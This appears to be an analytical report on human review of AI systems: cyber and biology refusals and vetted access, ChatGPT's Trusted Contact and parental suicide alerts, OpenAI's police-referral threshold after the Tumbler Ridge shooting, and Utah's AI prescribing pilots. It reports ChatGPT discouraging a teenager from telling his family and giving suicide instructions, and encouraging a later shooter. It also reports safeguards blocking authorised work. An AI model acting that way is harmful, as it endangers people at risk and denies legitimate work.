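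This turns a refusal into a short delay and perhaps a worse answer. The difference may not matter for a student's question about viruses, but it matters more to a researcher who chose the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't solve the problem. Opus has its own checks and may also refuse. Anthropic charges for some biology refusals that arrive before the model has written anything.

OpenAI also advises users to rephrase their requests more narrowly and leave out unnecessary details, but warns that different wording doesn't make a prohibited request acceptable. If the software keeps blocking clearly harmless or authorised work, users can contact support. This may improve the system or restore access, but it won't help much when someone needs an answer within hours.

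Both companies offer advance identity checks to people who regularly do sensitive work. OpenAI has one programme for vetted life-science organisations and another for security professionals, who can apply individually or through an employer. The security programme includes Daybreak Blue, the special access for defenders shown in the table. Daybreak Blue raised Astra's success rate at proving flaws from 2.4% to 92%, so the safeguards caused most of the failures with standard access. OpenAI still monitors vetted users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

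Approving users in advance does less harm than holding individual answers, because the wait comes before they start work. Anthropic aims to give applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program* a decision, or ask for more information, within seven business days. That is too long to wait for a single answer, but tolerable for a security team that will use the model for months. Small groups may fare worse, because individuals can get only the lowest of the programme's three levels of access. Biologists have fewer options at Anthropic. The company offered vetted organisations exemptions from some classifiers in 2025, but it is still considering how to open Fable to more dual-use biology research.

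When Anthropic approves people for cyber work, its classifiers block less of what they do, and they get their answers sooner. By default, Anthropic also requires them to accept data storage and human review of automated flags, so a person may check afterwards how they used those answers.

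## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact: the conversation continues while an alert waits for review

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, aims to protect the user, while the company's checks on biology and cyberattacks protect other people from what a user might do. An adult user can name a friend or relative, and ChatGPT may alert that person if the user later seems to be at serious risk of suicide. A trained reviewer has to approve the alert first, but the user can keep chatting in the meantime.

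### From choosing a contact to sending an alert

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. The feature starts working only if that person accepts the invitation within a week.
2. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk.
3. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to begin.
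4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice, for example by email or text message. Otherwise, the contact hears nothing.

The notice leaves out everything the user wrote. The sample on OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives the user's name, says the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and asks the contact to reach out. Leaving out the user's words protects their privacy, but the contact can't tell whether the user described a plan for that night or a passing thought. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide and to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger.

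OpenAI's announcement described the risk as self-harm, while its help pages now mention only suicide. Someone who writes about cutting themselves but has no wish to die might therefore not set off an alert.

According to OpenAI, a conversation goes to human reviewers only after ChatGPT has told the user that it may notify the contact. The user can then call the contact first, in which case the review delay may not matter. But the warning could also make the user stop writing or remove the contact, which OpenAI allows at any time.

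### What happens during the wait

Trusted Contact uses the mixed form of review, because OpenAI holds the alert for review but not the chatbot's answers. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT at 11 p.m. that he plans to kill himself, and the software flags the message immediately. He gets an answer within seconds. If the review takes 50 minutes, his sister, who is his trusted contact, gets a text at 11:50. If she is asleep, she may not read it until the morning.

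OpenAI promises human review of every notice and says it strives to finish in under one hour, but it hasn't published how often it meets that target. The target also covers only part of the delay, since the software may be slow to recognise the danger and the contact may be slow to see the notice. OpenAI warns users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

Holding the chatbot's answer for the same review would probably make things worse. The man would wait up to an hour for a reply, when ChatGPT could be giving him a crisis line number. OpenAI also trains the chatbot to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, the content that would most need to be held.

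The quality of the chatbot's answers matters because they may be the only help the user gets during the wait. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (October 2025) reported OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional resources 9% of the time. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests that suggest a bigger problem with the version for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, sent ChatGPT messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026, and in 23% afterwards, though after the launch it encouraged teenagers more often to talk to a trusted adult.

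### A false alert or a late one

A false alert could frighten a relative in the middle of the night and reveal something the user wanted to keep private. If the user was only writing a short story, the harm might be limited to an awkward phone call. But a user who feels betrayed might stop confiding in ChatGPT or in the relative, and a contact who has received several false alerts might ignore a real one.

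Human review prevents some of this, but it causes a smaller loss of privacy itself. Even if the reviewer dismisses the flag, a stranger has read a very personal conversation.

How much an hour's delay matters depends on how long the crisis lasts. *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, an article about OpenAI's 2025 safety measures, quotes a letter from experts saying that the most acute, life-threatening crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. A one-hour review would leave most of that time for someone to help, while a one-day review would take at least half of it. But someone who has already decided to die may act within minutes.

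Whether to review alerts before sending them depends on how many flags are false and how often a delay leads to a death. Suppose that 30 of every 100 flags are real emergencies and that reviewers always judge them correctly. Sending every alert immediately would wrongly alarm 70 contacts. Reviewing the flags first would spare those 70 but delay the other 30 alerts. If the delay led to a death in one of every 1,000 emergencies, OpenAI would avoid about 2,300 false alerts for each life lost.

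Most people would probably accept frightening 2,300 relatives to save one life, so the distress of false alerts is not enough to justify the review in this example. A better argument for review is that false alerts would drive users away. Suppose immediate alerts would save ten lives in every 1,000 emergencies, and reviewed alerts would save nine. Immediate alerts would then save fewer lives overall if false alerts led more than a tenth of the people at risk to turn the feature off.

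Reviewers also make mistakes. Each time they dismiss a real emergency, the contact gets no alert, which weakens the case for review. OpenAI hasn't published figures that could replace any of these assumptions. It acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through.

### The parental alerts that came first

For much of 2025, OpenAI had no Trusted Contact alerts. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

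That spring, a California teenager named Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before he killed himself. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions in its last messages. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The next month, OpenAI launched its alerts for parents, which go through human review much as Trusted Contact notices do. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it might sometimes raise a false alarm, but thought this better than staying silent. It has since extended the alerts to cover eating disorders and cases in which it bans a teenager's account for violent activity.

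The announcement did not specify a review time. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that parents could expect an alert hours after the software flagged a conversation. In tests Common Sense Media (2025) published that October, alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours later. OpenAI now has a one-hour target for parents too.

### What tests in 2026 found

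*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, provides the best evidence on whether OpenAI meets that target. In one test, staff created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as teenagers in crisis. One invented teenager, aged 14, asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The institute also received alerts during broader tests that ran for weeks.

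| Test | Messages | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts, conversations of up to an hour | Not stated | None |
| One account, before the August launch | 990, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | Two, after three hours and three days |
| One account, after the launch | 450, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource | Two, both within an hour |

Many of the 450 messages didn't describe a crisis, and one alert can cover a whole conversation, so two alerts don't mean that OpenAI missed the other 448. The new accounts triggered no alerts, which is more worrying, because a parent would surely want to know about a child who had spent an hour asking for help with suicide.

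The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework could describe a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert. But other explanations are possible. For example, the two accounts that produced alerts were paid, while the new accounts were free.

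OpenAI disputed the results. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that much of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the company's explanation that linking two accounts can take several hours because OpenAI has to check that it isn't connecting a child to the wrong adult. OpenAI said it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once that check is done.

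The Youth AI Safety Institute replied that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark without producing an alert. OpenAI's explanation might also account for the three-hour alert delay, but it is unlikely to account for the three-day one.

Even these delays don't measure how long the human review took. The institute timed them from the first serious message, so a long delay could mean that the software flagged the conversation late or that reviewers were slow to reach it. When no alert came, the software might have missed the danger or a reviewer might have dismissed the case. Testers could tell these stages apart more easily with Trusted Contact, because ChatGPT tells the user when a conversation goes to review.

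Apps designed for teenagers' mental health can respond faster. In the institute's tests of these apps, similar statements led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes, and a call is more likely than an email to wake someone up. But these apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, where more than a million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning, so OpenAI would find it harder to avoid a backlog.

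OpenAI has released little information about how often people use the alerts. A spokesperson told NPR that Trusted Contact had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. The company's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, in October 2026, included figures on screen time and break reminders, but news coverage of the report contained no figures on alerts or errors.

### Who gets an alert, and who should

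Trusted Contact can't help a user who hasn't set it up, however fast the review is. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer created a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type messages showing serious distress, and that it was working on adding the feature to voice conversations.

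Setting up a trusted contact early matters because people in crisis may find it harder to ask for help. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and they wanted a way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who had never told anyone about such thoughts. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden to others, so they may not want to name a contact.

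Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2024 at 29, was in that position. Her mother said in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that Sophie had complained of anxiety and poor sleep but told only ChatGPT how bad things were. Her parents could have learned much more from an alert if the feature had existed and she had been willing to name one of them as her trusted contact.

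Parental alerts don't depend on the teenager choosing a contact, but in Northeastern Global News, the researcher Canca questioned whether any teenager would willingly use a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents. Her colleague Schoene doubted that language models could do well at detecting risk beyond a limited set of keywords. In response to the privacy concern, OpenAI says that parents can't read the conversations and that they get only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

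Checking that the crisis is real may not be enough if the parent is part of the danger. The 14-year-old in the institute's test had an abusive father, and the tester wrote that the father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who checked only whether she was suicidal would approve an alert that was correct but could put her at greater risk. An adult can avoid this by choosing a safe contact. For a teenager, the reviewer would also need to consider who will receive the alert.

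## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting: review after delivery and the threshold for calling police

Trusted Contact alerts someone the user has chosen. When a user seems likely to attack other people, OpenAI can report the user to the police instead. In both cases, a person reviews the conversation before OpenAI contacts anyone, but the chatbot's answers are sent to the user without waiting for that review.

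In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers examined an account that its software had flagged. The company banned the user but didn't tell the police. The following February, the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada, that left eight people dead.

### What OpenAI knew

The clearest account of OpenAI's decision is a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's minister for AI later that month. She wrote that reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", so it closed the account without alerting the police.

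| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | After a flag by software and a review by people, OpenAI bans the account |
| August 2025 | OpenAI describes publicly when it may report users to the police |
| February 2026 | The shooting takes place. OpenAI discovers that the shooter had a second account and tells the police |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that under its current criteria it would report the first account |
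| April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its criteria, and families of the victims sue the company the next day |
| September 2026 | Thirty more people who were at the shooting sue, followed by the province of British Columbia |

The lawsuits give a different account of who made the decision. According to Claims Journal (2026), they allege that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting, that an internal safety team then recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed the recommendation. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the suits blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

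OpenAI disputes important parts of these allegations, but both sides agree that people at OpenAI reviewed the account months before the attack and that the company chose not to call the police.

### Too late, or too high a threshold?

Review after delivery can fail because nobody reads the conversation until the harm has happened, or because someone reads it in time but applies too high a threshold for acting. Either way, the police get no warning. Hiring more reviewers can fix slow review, but it doesn't lower a threshold that is too high.

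The evidence suggests that OpenAI's threshold for calling police mattered more in the Tumbler Ridge case than the speed of its review. OpenAI had finished the review by the end of June 2025. Even if the review had taken a month longer, police would have had more than half a year to act before the shooting if OpenAI had reported the case.

OpenAI has said it would now report the account, which supports this conclusion. But hindsight may have influenced that statement, because the company knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would be to give the old conversations to reviewers who didn't know the outcome, mixed with similar conversations from people who never hurt anyone.

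If the lawsuits are right, the reviewers thought the case was serious enough to report to the police, but more senior people overruled them. New written criteria would then help only if the executives followed them. OpenAI might do better to let its investigators contact the police without senior approval.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary admitted that the company found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. She didn't describe what the account contained. If the shooter used it to plan the attack, the most important conversations may never have reached a reviewer. The lawsuits allege that the shooter "simply followed OpenAI's own instructions" for creating a new account after a ban, according to Futurism.

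Banning the user also made the decision about the police more important. A reviewer who is unsure about someone can normally wait to see what they write next. OpenAI could not do this once it had closed the account, so it had to either report the user on the evidence it already had or rely on catching them again. A company that bans a suspicious user therefore has reason to set a lower threshold for calling the police than one that keeps watching the account. However, the chatbot may go on helping the user while the company watches.

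Holding ChatGPT's answers for review might not have prevented the attack. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted". A reviewer could have stopped that answer, but withholding an answer doesn't change what a user intends to do. The ban had already cut off ChatGPT's answers, until the shooter opened another account. Someone had to deal with the shooter in person, which OpenAI's staff couldn't do from an office. The police could at least have visited the shooter, though they might have failed too.

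### Target, means and timing

OpenAI has described its threshold for calling the police in several ways.

| Period | What justifies a report |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as OpenAI later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | An "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| February and April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if the user hasn't discussed a target, means and timing |

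OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said in August 2025 that the company "may" report such cases. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the "may" and wrote that it notifies the police.

The target is whom or what the user plans to attack, the means is the weapon or method, and the timing is when. A user who writes, "On Friday I'm taking my father's rifle to school," has given all three. Another user might spend weeks describing gun violence, praising past attackers and hinting that people will soon be sorry, without giving any of these details. OpenAI presents its new criteria as more flexible about missing details, which suggests that such gaps used to make it less likely to report a user to police, though it hasn't said that the old criteria required all three.

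The new criteria cover risk as well as planning, so a reviewer can act on a worrying pattern without finding a plan. This makes sense because someone who intends to attack a school doesn't need to explain the whole plan to a chatbot.

The word "imminent" is harder to reconcile with the Tumbler Ridge case. In June 2025 the attack was about eight months away, which few people would call imminent, yet OpenAI says it would now report that account. Either OpenAI interprets the word loosely, or it thinks reviewers should have inferred from the conversations that an attack could come soon. A reviewer who took the word literally could again decide not to report a similar account.

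O'Leary described the flexible criteria in February, before OpenAI published them in April. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work seems to have started before the shooting. If the company had already lowered its threshold by then, it could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary didn't mention whether it did. Reopening old cases would be an easy precaution whenever a company changes its criteria, because reviewers have already identified the users who came closest to the old threshold.

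### From a flag to a police report

In its April 2026 description, OpenAI sets out four stages:

1. Software flags an account or conversation. Besides classifiers and reasoning models, OpenAI uses lists of blocked terms and "hash-matching", which compares files with known harmful ones.
2. A trained reviewer dismisses the case, finds a violation or passes it on.
3. Staff investigate a small number of potentially serious cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
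4. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

OpenAI doesn't tell the police about most of its bans for violence. A good reason to require more evidence for a report than for a ban is that a user can appeal against a ban, but an appeal can't undo a police visit.

Each stage can also miss a dangerous user. Suppose the software flags 90% of users who are planning an attack, reviewers pass on 90% of those to investigators, and investigators report 90% of the remainder. The police then hear about only 73%. If OpenAI lowered the final threshold until investigators reported every dangerous user who reached them, the figure would rise to 81%. Raising it further would require improving the earlier stages. O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence, which could matter as much as the criteria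 for calling the police.

OpenAI's description gives no target time for any of the four stages, although the company aims to review Trusted Contact alerts within an hour. A case that needs experts and deeper investigation will probably take longer. The delay may be acceptable for an attack planned over months, but not for one planned for the same evening.

### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests.

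The number works out to a little over two referrals a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Without an earlier figure for comparison, it doesn't show whether the new criteria made any difference. Even a large increase could have come from better software or more users. Nobody outside the company can estimate precision, the share of reported users who were really dangerous, without data on outcomes.

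OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than it refers users to police. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it sent 126,597 reports between January and June 2026 to NCMEC, the American organisation that collects them. That is roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of police referrals. One reason is that an abusive image is usually illegal in itself, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do. A violent conversation, by contrast, may be a plan, a fantasy or a draft of a novel.

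OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom investigators accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

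The dates suggest that the authorities detained him around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200 referrals from the third quarter. It may still be a good example of a referral that protected a child, but it doesn't show how typical such results are.

The lawyer also complained that OpenAI had given investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers normally see. "I'd do it on Sunday" could be part of a plan or a line in a story that the chatbot had suggested, and the missing replies might show which.

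Information that passes through several agencies can also arrive late. At the request of Canadian ministers, O'Leary promised direct contacts with the country's police, so they would hear about potential violence sooner.

Anthropic has made at least one similar report. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her conversations, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat.

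According to the sheriff, the woman said she had used Claude like a "diary". If she believed nobody would read it, she probably didn't write the threat to frighten anyone, though she could still have meant it. A reviewer has to judge whether the user will act, which can be separate from whether the words are criminal.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including referrals by country, bans or the number of chats its software ends. The most useful additions would be the time from flag to decision, the results of police inquiries, and the number of attacks by people whose cases reviewers had dismissed.

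### A small team with too much to read

Slow review could explain other failures to report users, though not OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI also said in August 2025 that a "small team" reviews possible plans to harm others. In April 2026, responding to the first lawsuits, the company said it was strengthening how it assesses and escalates threats, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In its own lawsuit, British Columbia accuses the company of failing to deliver promised reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

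A backlog also makes it harder to lower the threshold. If reviewers refer more uncertain cases, investigators have more to examine, and a clear threat may wait behind many vague ones. Along with new criteria, OpenAI would need more staff or a way to put the most urgent cases first. Otherwise, lowering the threshold to prevent another case like Tumbler Ridge could create the problem that the Pulitzer Center describes.

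Software can reduce human reviewers' workload by acting during the conversation. According to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happened several times, OpenAI might temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT would also give all users less detail about past mass attacks.

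Ending a chat takes no reviewer's time and stops the chatbot from giving any more help. But it also removes any chance of ChatGPT calming the user down, which O'Leary described as one of OpenAI's aims. Reviewers would also have less text to judge, so they might find it harder to tell whether a user is dangerous or just angry. OpenAI hasn't published evidence on how often the feature stops a real threat. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably".

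### Should the threshold be lower?

The argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack can kill many people, while most unnecessary reports do much less harm. A company should therefore be willing to report someone who will probably never attack anybody.

But police visits can also be deadly. In a hypothetical example, a lower threshold leads to 800 more reports every quarter, police prevent half of the attacks that the reported users would otherwise carry out, each attack would kill two people, and one in every 1,000 police visits ends in a death.

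| Share of the 800 users who would attack | Lives saved | Deaths from police visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If 1 in 100 of the additional people reported would have attacked someone, the reports prevent ten times as many deaths as they cause, even though 792 of the 800 people would not have attacked anyone. If it is 1 in 1,000, the reports save no lives overall and put hundreds of people through a frightening experience. The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how well reviewers can identify dangerous users, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures that would show this.

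Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected objections soon after OpenAI described its policy in August 2025. Many readers feared that sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis would make the situation worse. Al-Sibai mentions a man whom police killed earlier that year during a crisis involving an AI chatbot. OpenAI could reduce this danger by telling police about signs of mental illness so they could send someone with suitable training, though not every town has such a person available.

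#### False reports

Al-Sibai also raised the possibility of "swatting", a hoax meant to get armed police sent to someone else's home. The hoaxer could pose as the victim and describe a planned attack to ChatGPT.

Requiring a target, means and timing offers little protection against hoaxes, because a hoaxer can easily invent all three. It may even make a detailed hoax look more serious than a real attacker's vague messages. A reviewer might learn more from the account's history. A new account that immediately produces a complete plan with a name and address should make a reviewer suspect a hoax. But reviewers can't ignore new accounts, since a banned user may have created one.

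#### Privacy

As with Trusted Contact, a false flag can expose a private conversation to OpenAI's staff even if the company never contacts anyone. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people also read ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these messages contain sensitive personal information. If OpenAI promised to limit safety reviews, users would therefore get only part of the privacy they might expect.

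In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy is a weaker reason not to report when the user threatens somebody else. A suicidal adult can decide whether to name a trusted contact, but the children at a school have no say in the risk they face if a stranger's threats go unreported.

Some critics expected OpenAI to gradually report more kinds of behaviour under public and government pressure. It has since broadened its criteria for reporting violence, and after the shooting it promised Canadian ministers that it would continue to strengthen them. So the critics were partly right, although many people would consider this change an improvement. Publishing the criteria and the number of reports in each category is probably the better protection against further expansion, because the public could then notice when either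 changes.

#### People who stop seeking help

Someone with violent thoughts may want to talk about them because they don't want to act on them. If they fear a police visit, they may say nothing, and then ChatGPT can't calm them down or direct them to a professional. The public defender Stephen Hardwick pointed out that the risk of a report could also make AI tools difficult for criminal defence lawyers to use, since they often write about crimes.

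OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the privacy people expect from a therapist, lawyer or doctor. That standard would still allow some police reports, since therapists can break confidentiality when a patient seriously threatens someone. But a therapist usually knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant. OpenAI's reviewers are strangers who read the conversation afterwards, and the company's description of its process doesn't mention them speaking to the user before it calls the police.

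Flexible criteria may make this problem worse, because users can't easily predict what will lead to a report. Someone who knew that OpenAI reported only detailed plans could safely admit to violent thoughts. Under the new criteria, the same person might reasonably wonder whether several angry conversations would be enough. OpenAI could reassure some users by publishing realistic examples of conversations that it would and wouldn't report. These would also give attackers some idea of what not to say, but attackers can already avoid detection by not telling the chatbot what they plan to do.

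## Medicine: approval before delivery, then checks afterwards

At the companies described so far, reviewers concentrate on what software or a user has flagged. In two pilots in Utah, by contrast, doctors start by reviewing every prescription an AI system proposes, and review becomes looser if the results are good.

The newer pilot began on 5 October 2026. Utah approved software from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

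### From a face scan to a prescription

An adult in Utah downloads Nolla's app, proves their identity, answers health questions and scans their face from five angles. The software analyses the acne and any excess oil, then scores the acne's severity (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The score measures how severe the acne is, not how much harm a wrong prescription could do. Within about 10 to 15 minutes, the patient gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

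The AI has to refer some patients to a doctor. Sunil mentions severe and complex cases. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds patients who need medicines that aren't applied to the skin, and those whose weekly check-ins show that the treatment isn't working. Patients can also message a doctor themselves.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

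1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed on.

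To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Requiring a doctor's approval at first limits harm while the AI's error rate is unknown, and it lets the company estimate that rate. If the estimate is low, making every patient wait for a doctor prevents little harm, so the company can review cases afterwards instead. Acne suits this approach because using the wrong cream, or waiting another day for the right one, rarely does lasting damage.

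The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and covers only what Nolla's safety protocol describes. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore has a financial reason to look for mistakes even when doctors read only one case in ten.

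### The earlier pilot for renewals

Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has used AI in Utah to renew prescriptions that a doctor or other licensed professional has already written. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the rules for renewing prescriptions with software. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records, for a more recent prescription, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the renewal seems appropriate,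 it goes to the patient's pharmacy.

| Stage | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Review of a sample | 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

Doctronic's AI has to pass a request to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts (for example, a newer prescription has a different dose) or the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Requests passed to a doctor still wait for a person after the first stage ends, so the later stages resemble the systems in earlier sections, in which software selects what a person sees.

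Sources differ on how to count the 250. The agreement refers to patients, but Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. If 250 patients are spread over 191 drugs, only one or two may take any particular drug. Doctors could approve all 250 renewals and still know almost nothing about how well the AI handles a blood thinner. Counting by category would give much better evidence, but more patients would have to wait for approval.

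### What 100 cases can show

Suppose the doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the AI made a mistake in 1% of cases, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. At an error rate of 3%, that chance falls to about 5%. So 100 cases without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%.

If the error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

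| Cases reviewed with no errors | Error rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 3% error rate may be acceptable if the worst result is irritated skin, but not if a patient could bleed to death. To show that fatal errors happen less than once in 10,000 prescriptions, doctors would have to review 30,000 cases without finding one. Doctronic received 2,317 requests in its first nine months, so reaching 30,000 at that rate would take almost ten years.

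Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Such tests make a high error rate less likely, but they may not include enough blurred photos or patients who forget to mention another medicine.

The 95% agreement target is also less demanding than it sounds. It allows five disagreements in 100 cases, and a system that doctors would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run has about a 6% chance of meeting it by luck. But a disagreement isn't always an error, since two good doctors may prefer different creams.

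Meeting the requirement of no serious adverse events in the first stage provides little evidence about the AI itself, because two doctors have had the chance to remove any dangerous prescription. The absence of such events shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together. The second stage is the first test of what happens to patients when the AI prescribes alone.

The rule of three also assumes that later cases resemble the early ones and that the AI stays the same. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello warns that a company may be able to change its system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. One of Doctronic's founders says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That could help patients, but the earlier error rate would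 no longer apply. A sensible condition would be that any major change triggers a return to approval before delivery for at least a few hundred cases.

### What doctors found in the renewal pilot

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, the published percentages work out roughly as follows:

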